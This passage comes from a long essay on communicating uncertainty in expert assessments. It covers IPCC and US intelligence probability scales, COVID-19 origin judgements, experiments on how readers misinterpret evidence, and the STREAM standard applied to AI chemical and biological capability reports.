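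The confidence levels show that the team had good grounds for ruling out very low values and weaker grounds for ruling out very high ones. A government planning for the worst case would care most about the high values, and "very unlikely" alone would have hidden the weaker support for ruling them out. The statement about 6°C fits poorly with the guidance, which in one place calls for high confidence before authors assign a likelihood and in another only lets them omit the confidence level when it is high.

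Eight years later, the Sixth Assessment Report gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, again with high confidence. The new range lies inside the old one, which is consistent with the earlier report's high confidence.

### Guidance for the next climate report

The Seventh Assessment Report appears to be using the 2010 rules. IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop, which the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the source of confidence statements and describes medicine's GRADE system as complementary. IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the report's physical-science volume between 10 August and 2 October.

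Supplementary guidance may yet bring changes. In a January 2026 preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, argue that the framework is hard to apply and that report authors often rely on expert judgement where they should use a repeatable process. For studies of how well climate policies have worked, they propose basing confidence on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise all the relevant research by a stated method. This would make ratings easier to check, but only for questions that already have such a review.

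### US intelligence and Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its current form in 2015, sets standards for written analysis by US intelligence agencies. Like the IPCC, it ties probability words to numbers, but it uses different numbers.

| IPCC term | Probability | Directive 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
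| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60 per cent chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Readers often misjudge such terms even with the correct table of definitions in front of them.

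Under the directive, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of their sources, and on their understanding of the topic. The directive doesn't define the confidence levels, but published assessments usually do. In these definitions, high confidence means good information from several sources, moderate confidence means credible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful information.

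The directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can lead readers to merge the two ratings into one. An analyst would instead write, "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement because three independent sources support it." The separate sentence also leaves room to give the reason for the confidence level, which is often more useful than the level itself.

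### The origin of COVID-19

The agencies' assessments of how the pandemic began show what can happen to a confidence level once a report becomes public. In 2021 President Biden asked the agencies whether the virus first reached humans from an infected animal or through a laboratory incident. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a summary of their answers that August and a further report in June 2023. The CIA, previously undecided, announced its view in January 2025.

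| Date | Natural origin | Laboratory or research origin | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council (low confidence) | One agency, later identified as the FBI (moderate) | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the Council | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | No announced change | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low), CIA (low) | One agency |

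The 2023 confidence levels for the FBI and the Department of Energy come from press reports. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the Department of Energy story that February under the headline "Lab Leak Most Likely Origin of Covid-19 Pandemic, Energy Department Now Says". The article explained that the department had low confidence, but anyone who saw only the headline learned the direction of the judgement and nothing about its basis. In January 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA "Now Favors Lab Leak Theory". The Associated Press put the agency's low confidence in its headline, so limited space can't be the only reason other headlines left it out.

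The CIA's shift toward a laboratory origin did not come from new intelligence, according to press reports at the time, though readers of the headlines could have concluded that the evidence for one was growing. The agency added that both explanations remained plausible, and five other bodies still leaned toward a natural origin. Counting agencies is a poor way to settle the question because they were largely interpreting the same material, so their judgments aren't independent, just as the results of several AI tests with one shared flaw aren't. The 2021 summary attributed the agencies' differences mainly to how they weighed intelligence reports against scientific papers, and to gaps in both.

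The official wording may have contributed to the problem. The 2021 summary put "low confidence" and "most likely" in the same sentence, and so did reporters' summaries of the department's view. "Most likely" isn't one of the directive's terms, so the official sentence may not have broken the rule, but it created the difficulty that the rule was meant to prevent. The summary also gave no probability. An explanation that is more likely than its only serious rival could be 51 or 90 per cent likely, and readers couldn't tell which the agencies meant.

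### What should a reader believe?

The main objection to paired scales is that nobody has defined how the two scales relate. Suppose a report calls an outcome "very likely" but gives the judgement low confidence. The authors may have allowed for their poor evidence before they chose "very likely". In that case, a reader with no other information should adopt a probability of about 90 per cent. Or they may have reported what their analysis showed and left the reader to allow for the chance that the analysis was bad.

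The difference can be large. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the analysis is worthless, and would otherwise put the outcome at 50 per cent, she should lower 90 per cent to

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

But if the authors had already lowered their figure to 90 per cent for the same reason, she has counted the doubt twice. She can't tell from the phrase "very likely, low confidence" whether they had.

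The philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich argues in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2017) that the IPCC's framework has serious conceptual problems even on a charitable reading, and he turns to decision theory for a replacement. Critics cited in Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* also complain that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. Janzwood interviewed lead authors from later special reports and recommended clearer instructions.

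Readers may also be unsure which part of a finding a confidence level covers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* discusses an IPCC paragraph about climate tipping points that ends with "medium confidence". It seems clear from the paragraph that more warming would have worse effects, so a rating of only medium confidence is puzzling unless it applies to some narrower part of the claim. Putting each claim in its own sentence would remove that confusion, but not the deeper one about how confidence and probability relate.

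### A proposed meaning: confidence in a range

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend a model that they first published in 2018. It treats confidence as something that authors can gain by being less precise. Suppose a team is judging whether a glacier will disappear by 2100. With invented numbers, it might make three statements:

- The probability is between 90 and 95 per cent (low confidence).
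- The probability is between 80 and 97 per cent (medium confidence).
- The probability is between 70 and 99 per cent (high confidence).

Each range contains the one before it. In the model, every range comes from a set of probability distributions that the team considers credible, and the team becomes more confident in the range as it adds distributions to the set. "Very likely, low confidence" and "likely, high confidence" can therefore both correctly describe the same outcome. A reader who needs a well-founded judgement uses the wide range, while one with little at stake might accept the narrow one.

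This gives the phrase a definite meaning and removes the temptation to discount 90 per cent by a private formula. It also fits the finding on climate sensitivity, where the team gained confidence by giving a range three degrees wide. But a comment on the 2018 paper, *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, argues that the IPCC cannot implement the model coherently and that adopting it could mislead readers. Bradley and colleagues reply that the criticism depends on two misunderstandings of their proposal.

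Even if they are right, the model explains only how a team's high-confidence range should relate to its low-confidence range, not how much evidence the team needs to call its confidence high. A cautious team and a bold one could both follow the model perfectly and publish different ranges from the same studies, so the traceable account would still be necessary.

### Another repair: how far could new information move the estimate?

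Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study national security decisions, take a different view in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), which examines the debate in spring 2011 over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Officials' estimates ran from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that one can always condense such a range into a single probability when making a decision. They think confidence is most useful when it indicates how far that probability might shift with new information.

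Suppose two analysts each put an event at 60 per cent. One expects records next month that are equally likely to raise her estimate to 80 or lower it to 40. The other knows of no obtainable evidence that would move his estimate by more than two points. If both must act today and can't reverse their decision later, the two estimates may call for the same choice. If they can wait a month, only the first analyst has much reason to. Her possible later estimates must average 60 per cent, because if she expected the records to raise her estimate on balance, she should have raised it already.

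A forecast of a probability's resilience, meaning how stable it will be when further evidence arrives, is more informative than "low confidence". The 2021 intelligence summary on COVID-19's origins partly supplied such a forecast. The agencies wrote that they could not give a more definitive explanation without new information, such as evidence of how the virus passed from an animal to a person or that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus beforehand. They also thought China's cooperation would probably be necessary. Readers could infer that the estimates might in principle change a lot, but perhaps not soon.

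The CIA's later shift shows one limit of the proposal. Analysts can change their minds by looking again at old evidence, and a statement about new information wouldn't cover that. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) treats responsiveness to new information as one of three things people mean by confidence. The other two are how reliable the available evidence is and how widely reasonable opinions range. In a survey experiment, each of the three had a distinct effect on how national security professionals viewed high-stakes decisions, which is a good reason not to use one word for all of them.

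None of these repairs shows how strong the evidence is. An agency that put the probability of a laboratory origin at 60 per cent might have started at 60 and found nothing that changed its estimate, or started at 10 and found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5. Without knowing which, a reader who started from a different probability can't work out what her own should now be.

### Are the probabilities any good?

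One can at least check a stated probability against events. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were good at giving higher probabilities to events that occurred than to events that didn't, and senior analysts were better at it than junior ones. Their probabilities were also very well calibrated. When they erred, they were mostly underconfident, giving probabilities less extreme than their record justified, especially on harder questions and on ones that mattered more to policy.

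Mandel and Barnes could then improve the forecasts retrospectively by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent. An agency that keeps such records could make the same correction to its future forecasts. The results are encouraging, but they come from one country's analysts and from forecasts whose outcomes became clear. They don't show how well the same people would judge a disputed past event, such as how a pandemic started, when the truth may never be known.

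The IPCC's likelihood terms are harder to score for accuracy than single probabilities would be, because each term covers a range. "Likely" means a probability of 66 to 100 per cent, so if 100 outcomes were called "likely", either 70 or all 100 of them could occur and be consistent with the term. Many of the outcomes also lie decades ahead and can't be scored yet.

A more basic problem with confidence levels is that counting events can't show they were wrong, because "low confidence" doesn't predict that an event will happen less often. Suppose an agency makes 200 forecasts at 70 per cent, half with high confidence and half with low. If it is well calibrated, about 70 events in each half will occur, whether it chose the confidence levels carefully or by tossing a coin.

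One could instead test whether the confidence labels mean what they are supposed to mean. If low confidence means that an estimate is sensitive to new information, low-confidence estimates should change more than high-confidence ones when new information arrives. Gartlehner and colleagues tested medical evidence grades in a similar way. An agency could run this test only if it kept its old estimates and recorded why it changed each one. It would also have to distinguish estimates that stayed the same because they were well founded from those that stayed the same because nobody found anything new.

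### Certainty in the International AI Safety Report

The nearest AI counterpart to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes the first full edition, by 96 experts, as the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. He argues that the report is not a way of forming a scientific consensus and should not become one. Its writers could use work that had not been peer reviewed, and judged its quality themselves.

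The 2026 edition expresses certainty and disagreement mainly in ordinary prose rather than on fixed scales. For example, it reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" could mean a probability of 5 per cent or 60 per cent. Readers also cannot tell from the phrase whether the tests found evidence of danger or were too weak to exclude it. An intelligence analyst following Directive 203 would have to choose a probability term and explain the basis for it separately.

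Writers can convey disagreement well in prose if they say what people disagree about. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough for humans to lose control of them. It described experts as divided about the following several years, with some finding loss of control implausible, others finding it likely, and others seeing a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. A single "medium confidence" rating for the whole topic would have hidden both the agreement about existing systems and the range of views about later ones.

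Under the IPCC's rules, where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only their ratings of evidence and agreement, without a probability or confidence level. The AI report could add similar ratings, labelling the judgement about existing systems "high agreement" and the forecast "low agreement", and rating the evidence for each. Its writers would not have to settle on a probability that many of them would reject.

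## How readers interpret statements about evidence

Separate ratings for evidence, confidence and probability are useful only if readers keep them separate. Psychologists have tested whether they do for more than thirty years, mostly on students, online volunteers and mock jurors. In these experiments, readers sometimes took weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it, or took "low confidence" to mean that the claim was less likely. Small changes in wording made some of these mistakes much less common.

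### Extreme results from small samples

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) tested whether people give enough weight to sample size. They asked 35 students to imagine spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing whether that side is heads or tails. The students saw the results of several series of spins and said how confident they were that the coin favoured heads.

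Only the lead of heads over tails matters here. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 3/2 for the claim that the coin favours heads, and each tail has a ratio of 2/3, so a lead of five has a ratio of (3/2)⁵, or about 7.6, however many spins it took. Someone who starts at even odds should end up 88 per cent confident that the coin favours heads, but the students became less confident as the series got longer.

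| Result | Correct probability | Students' median answer | Likelihood ratio implied by that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 88% | 92.5% | 12 |
| 7 heads in 9 spins | 88% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 11 heads in 17 spins | 88% | 64.5% | 1.8 |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% | 1.5 |

Griffin and Tversky concluded that people respond too much to the "strength" of evidence and too little to its "weight". By strength they mean how extreme a result looks (here, the share of heads), and by weight they mean how far one can rely on it, which depends on the number of spins. They compare this to a letter of recommendation, where strength is how warm the letter is and weight is how credible the writer is. The likelihood ratio is a separate quantity that depends on both. For example, one head in one spin is as extreme as a result can be, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

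Readers can easily make the same mistake with test results. Suppose models that lack an ability fail each task 60 per cent of the time, and models that have it fail 40 per cent of the time. Five failures in five tasks and nineteen failures in thirty-three are then equally strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, but "failed every task" sounds far more convincing. An experiment with 35 students and an imaginary coin can't show how large this effect would be among people who read evaluations professionally.

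### Readers respond too little to strong evidence

A likelihood ratio takes account of both how extreme a result is and how large the sample is, so reporting one ought to help. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers in which researchers had shown people such ratios, mostly in invented criminal cases. Many of the experiments recorded how probable participants thought the claim was before and after they read the expert's testimony. If both answers are converted to odds, dividing the odds after the testimony by the odds before it gives the ratio that the participant in effect used. Someone whose odds move from 1:4 to 2:1 has treated the evidence as having a ratio of 8, whatever ratio the expert reported.

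The average effective ratio was almost always much closer to 1 than the expert's ratio was. When the expert reported a ratio of one million (60 decibans), the median participant often used a ratio below ten. In most experiments, people gave more weight to larger ratios, though perhaps only in one large step. When Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested five ratios, participants were about equally convinced by 5 and 55. They were more convinced by 550, but no more convinced by 5,500 or 550,000 than by 550. Morrison and colleagues suggest that readers may sort ratios into small and large, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

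Some of this caution is reasonable. Thompson and Newman (2015) found that people gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than when it came from a shoeprint, and they may well have been right to trust the shoeprint examiner less. But reducing a ratio of a million to ten because the examiner might be wrong makes sense only if the reader expects a false link in one case out of ten.

Explaining likelihood ratios to people did little to help them use the ratios correctly. In an experiment by Thompson and colleagues (2025), participants watched a video of an expert testifying about a voice recording, and some also received an explanation of what the ratio meant. Of 232 people who received the explanation, 7 updated their odds as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 2 of 272 who did not receive it. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the ratio as the odds of the claim itself. For people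 who began at even odds, the fallacy produces the correct answer, so these figures leave them out. In the same groups, 13 per cent of those with the explanation and 17 per cent of those without it gave answers that fitted the fallacy.

People accept the fallacy much more often when somebody else states it. Bali and colleagues (2021) showed participants a written version and asked whether it was correct. Of those who had earlier read numerical likelihood ratios, 93 per cent failed to reject it, as did 84 per cent of those who had read verbal ratings of support. Morrison and colleagues suspect that participants approved of the statement because it looked like the testimony. If so, most readers would probably also accept a news story that misstates an evaluator's ratio in familiar words.

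Readers who correctly judge the strength of evidence may still not act on that judgment. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people eligible for jury service could tell stronger expert testimony from weaker, but their verdicts did not consistently vary in proportion to its strength.

### When weak support counts against a claim

Readers can also mistake the direction of weak evidence. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman named this the weak evidence effect in *When good evidence goes bad* (2011). In an example given by their university (Brown University, 2011), people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some first read that a bill passed by the Senate offered buyers a $250 tax credit, and they gave lower estimates than those who had not. Other people who saw only the sentence about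 the credit, however, rated it as favourable evidence.

The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In two of the five experiments, participants could take $10 or gamble on receiving $30 if a predicted event happened. One gamble was on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives in 2010. Some of that experiment's 98 participants read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race, and they were less willing to bet on the party than those who had not read about the endorsement (Scharfenberg, 2011, *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*).

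Fernbach and his colleagues think people who read about one weak cause focus on it and forget other causes. Without the endorsement, participants might have thought about the economy or the president's popularity, which were better reasons to expect a Republican win. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* supports this explanation. Its participants learned about invented categories, such as a type of star, and predicted one feature from another. They neglected alternative causes even when they could see a diagram of them. When the experimenters stated whether the alternatives were present or absent, the predictions came close to the correct values.

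All five original experiments asked for quick, intuitive judgements, as Fernbach told ABC News (2011). He thought weak evidence probably affects slower decisions too, but the experiments did not test that.

When a forensic expert describes evidence of guilt as weak, readers may treat it as evidence against guilt. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and workers recruited online. Two groups of mock jurors read about evidence that pointed towards guilt. Those told that it had a likelihood ratio of 4.5 became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty. Those given the matching phrase from a verbal scale, "weak or limited" support, became less inclined to think so, according to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*.

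In a follow-up published in 2014, Martire's group gave 404 people a short summary of a burglary trial and varied how the expert expressed the result. The table shows how many of those given weak evidence of guilt wrongly became less convinced that the defendant was guilty.

| How the expert expressed weak support for guilt | Share who moved towards innocence |
|---|---|
| Verbal phrase alone | 64% |
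| Mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Verbal phrase with the whole scale and its numbers | 32% |
| Likelihood ratio alone | 13% |

Showing the whole scale probably helps because readers can see that "weak" is the lowest grade of support for guilt, rather than a polite way to express doubt about it. In later experiments with stronger evidence, only small shares of people moved the wrong way, and some of them may not have been paying attention. The effect also did not appear in 2013 when the testimony gave "weak or limited" support to the claim that the defendant was innocent.

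Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) offer a possible explanation for this difference in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*. They argue that weak evidence should backfire when it comes from someone who wants to persuade and would have shown stronger evidence if they had it. They tested this with a game about five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. Two contestants can see all the sticks, but each may reveal only one. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below.

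The 723 participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show. They then acted as the judge and gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Two-thirds expected a contestant to show his strongest stick. When the contestant who wanted a high average showed a stick of only six inches, or his rival showed one of four, these participants moved against the contestant who showed it, to an average of 34.7. The other third stayed at 50.1.

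The first group's reasoning was sound. If the longest of the five sticks is six inches and the other four are anywhere between one and six, the average is probably about four. A six-inch stick is weak evidence of a high average if somebody picked it at random, but fairly good evidence of a low average if someone arguing for a high one chose it. But the experimenters did not assign people to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

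Mock jurors may likewise assume that an expert who testifies about incriminating evidence is helping the prosecution, and so take "weak support" to mean that the prosecution has nothing better. They would have no such reason to discount weak support for innocence. This assumption doesn't obviously explain why the number 4.5 worked so much better than the phrase, unless people who saw only the number didn't realise that it was low. Misunderstanding of the word "weak" and distrust of how the evidence was chosen are probably both at work. Better wording can help with the misunderstanding, but a reader who distrusts a developer's choice of tests needs to know which other tests the developer ran.

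### Words that point towards yes or no

Wording can affect decisions even when readers agree on the probability. In *The directionality of verbal probability expressions* (1999), Teigen and Brun asked people to advise a friend considering a new treatment for migraine. About nine in ten recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only about a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". People understood both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 30 per cent.

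Teigen and Brun use the term "directionality" for whether a phrase draws attention to the reasons why something might happen, as "some possibility" does, or to the reasons why it might not, as "quite uncertain" does. Directionality is different from the direction of the evidence, because an evaluator could use either phrase to describe the same results. The evaluator could write that there is "some possibility" that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or that it is "quite uncertain" that it can. Both sentences could be honest, but a manager might well delay the model's release after reading the first and approve it after reading the second.

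Numbers make vague terms clearer and leave readers less freedom to interpret them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports. Readers took terms such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when each sentence included the numerical range beside the term.

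Numerical definitions of probability terms help readers more when they appear beside the term in the text. In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested the terms used by US intelligence agencies on 924 people. Without definitions, 32 per cent of interpretations matched the official ones on average. Putting the numerical range in brackets after the term raised this to 66 per cent. Definitions helped little when readers had to click to open a table or move the mouse over the term to see them.

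### Confidence, quality and trust

When a report gives both a probability and a confidence level, readers tend to merge them. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) tested this in two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second with 624. Lower confidence affected where participants placed an estimate more than how wide a range of values they allowed around it, although lower confidence should widen that range. The analysts, who write such statements as part of their job, also confused confidence with probability.

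People can mistake low-quality evidence for evidence of a smaller effect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection. Everyone saw the same numbers, but some people were told that the quality of the evidence was high, some that it was low, and some nothing about its quality. Those told it was low trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective. These differences were small, at about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. People told nothing about quality responded much like those told it was high.

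This last result is a reason to include a rating of evidence quality even when it is awkward, because readers who see no rating may assume that the evidence is good.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that readers' trust in a figure and its source fell only slightly when they were told the figure was uncertain. Many authors worry about losing readers' trust this way. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC's news website, on topics including unemployment and global warming. Some readers saw only an estimate, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw a sentence warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when the warning was in words.

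The range may have reduced trust less than the vague warning because a range shows how large the uncertainty is. These experiments mostly concerned official statistics, where readers have little reason to suspect the author of wanting a particular answer. Readers may be more suspicious of developers who report on their own models. Some loss of trust is also the right response to weak evidence, so an evaluator shouldn't aim to keep trust as high as possible.

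### Do executives and regulators read differently?

Almost all of these results come from lay readers. There is less evidence about professionals, but it suggests that expertise reduces the mistakes without eliminating them. Taroni and Aitken (1998) showed people statements from real trial transcripts, including some that contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Students of forensic medicine accepted those statements 69 per cent of the time and students of forensic science 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for criminal justice professionals.

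Professionals may also be unaware of their mistakes. When van Straalen and colleagues (2020) asked 269 detectives, prosecutors, judges and other professionals about fingerprint reports, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, and the participants generally overestimated how well they had understood the reports. An evaluator will therefore learn more by asking an executive to explain what a summary means than by asking whether it is clear.

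Stating probabilities as numbers rather than words can change what officials decide. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for further information than those given words, which counters the common fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who estimated badly.

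Most experiments also show readers only a few sentences, while regulators may read hundreds of pages. When Bali and Martire (2025) gave lay readers an entire forensic report, the format of its conclusion did not significantly affect how they assessed the evidence. *Current state*, a paper on interpreting DNA evidence, notes that this conflicts with earlier studies based on short extracts, and that other parts of a full report also affect how people judge it. The choice between a phrase and a ratio may therefore matter less to a regulator who reads a whole evaluation than to an executive who sees only the summary. None of these experiments used statements about AI risk, so evaluators who rely on them should test their own wording on its intended readers.

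### Wording rules

Printing numbers beside verbal terms has the best support, from experiments with large samples on two topics. The other rules below rest on fewer experiments or on inferences from them.

- Put the number or range in the same sentence as the verbal term. Readers seldom benefit from a table of definitions that they have to look up.
- State the direction outright when the evidence is weak. "The result slightly favours the claim that the model lacks the ability" is safer than "there is weak support for the claim".
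- If a rating comes from a scale, print the whole scale beside it, so that readers can see that "weak" is still a grade of support.
- Give the number of trials next to any striking result, together with its likelihood ratio if there is one. Readers who see only "failed every task" may not ask how many tasks there were.
- Describe both outcomes when a phrase could steer the decision. "A 30 per cent chance that the model can do this and a 70 per cent chance that it can't" leaves less room for slant than either half alone.
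- Explain low confidence as a range or a reason. "Our estimate is 20 per cent, but anything from 5 to 50 is plausible" tells readers to widen the estimate rather than move it.
- State the quality of the evidence even when it is poor.
- List every test that was run, including those that went badly, so that readers don't have to guess whether the author chose the best one.

An evaluator who follows these rules might replace "There is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability" with "The model solved none of the three tasks we tried. A model that lacks the ability is about four times as likely to fail all three as a model that has it, so this result slightly favours the claim that the model lacks it. We ran no other tests of this ability."

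## What an AI evaluation report can say about its evidence

Developers can describe their evidence precisely only if someone has recorded what each test was for, how the team ran it, and which results would have counted as unfavorable. Published reports often omit these details. Since 2025 several groups have proposed reporting formats to fix this, but most focus more on how a test was done than on how strongly its result supports a conclusion.

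### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that a developer should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and leaves out red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps human novices. The criteria fall into six groups:

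- the threat that each test relates to (3 criteria)
- the test's construction and marking (9)
- elicitation (3)
- the model's scores (3)
- human or other scores for comparison (5)
- the developer's interpretation of the results (5)

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report gets 0 if it misses the minimum, 0.5 if it meets it, and 1 if it also meets all or most of the rest. Only the report's own contents count, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about those details.

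Three of the criteria bear directly on strength.

| Topic | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| What a score can show | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would count, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before testing |
| How the tests support the conclusion | The conclusion and its effect on the developer's decisions | How much each test contributed, and what other evidence mattered |
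| What would have overturned the conclusion | The results that would have changed it | Whether the developer registered them beforehand, in public or with a credible third party |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate score ranges with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. In the example, the developer states in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that the model lacks an expert's skill, because answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would need to test further. The developer also acknowledges that about 30 per cent of the questions concern techniques that most weapon-makers would probably not use.

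Likelihood ratios make the difference between the two results clearer. Suppose a score below 60 per cent occurs in 70 of 100 tests of models that lack the skill, and in 5 of 100 tests of models that have it. A score below 60 per cent then has a ratio of 0.70/0.05, or 14, for the claim that the model lacks the skill, while a higher score has a ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3, for the claim that the model has it. McCaslin and colleagues neither ask for these ratios nor define "strong" numerically, so two developers could use the word for very different evidence.

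A score range also means little unless the elicitation method is specified. In an example for another criterion, a hypothetical model averages 47.3 per cent under standard conditions. With extra supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts, it averages 63.7 per cent. If both figures came from the troubleshooting test, the developer could report strong evidence against the skill using the first figure, or some evidence for it using the second. A developer who sets the threshold in advance but chooses the elicitation method afterwards can still choose which conclusion to report.

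To show how much each test contributed, the example report labels its sources "primary", "important", "supporting" or "minor" evidence. This is better than an unranked list, but the labels rank the tests by relevance and leave out the direction of their results. The "primary" source is a study of how much the model helps novices, and the report explains why the study was realistic but not whether it made the developer more or less worried.

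The example of what would overturn a conclusion is more useful, because it lets readers see how close the model came to a higher risk level. The developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

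Such a rule is useful only if a dangerous model would probably trigger it. If a dangerous model had only a one in five chance of meeting three of the five conditions, it would not trigger the rule 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favor of the model not being dangerous, given that it did not trigger the rule, could then be no more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. A developer could therefore publish and register an overturning condition and get full credit for a test that provides almost no evidence.

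McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM grades the reporting, so a report can meet every criterion even if the tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws. They warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### How three model reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write the STREAM standard, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, and the companies had released them between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed.

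Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report even partly met the other seven, including the criterion on what would have overturned the conclusion. Single tests met fewer criteria, since each report included some details that the others left out. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

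Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but Reed and colleagues also want the companies to explain how results on several tests would combine to change the overall conclusion. They accept that a developer may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, so they ask for an indicative list that the developer can revise later.

Anthropic's 2026 report on Opus 4.6 illustrates why a threshold for each test isn't enough. Once the model had roughly reached the thresholds for AI research, the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. To check the company's conclusion, a reader would need to know which survey answers would have reversed it.

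Missing details can hide even the direction of the evidence. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test, but it gives readers a much better idea of what the scores mean.

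In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, but both models may have been too close to the test's ceiling for it to show a difference in capability. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

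These are three reports from a single season, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### Who ran the test, and who is reading

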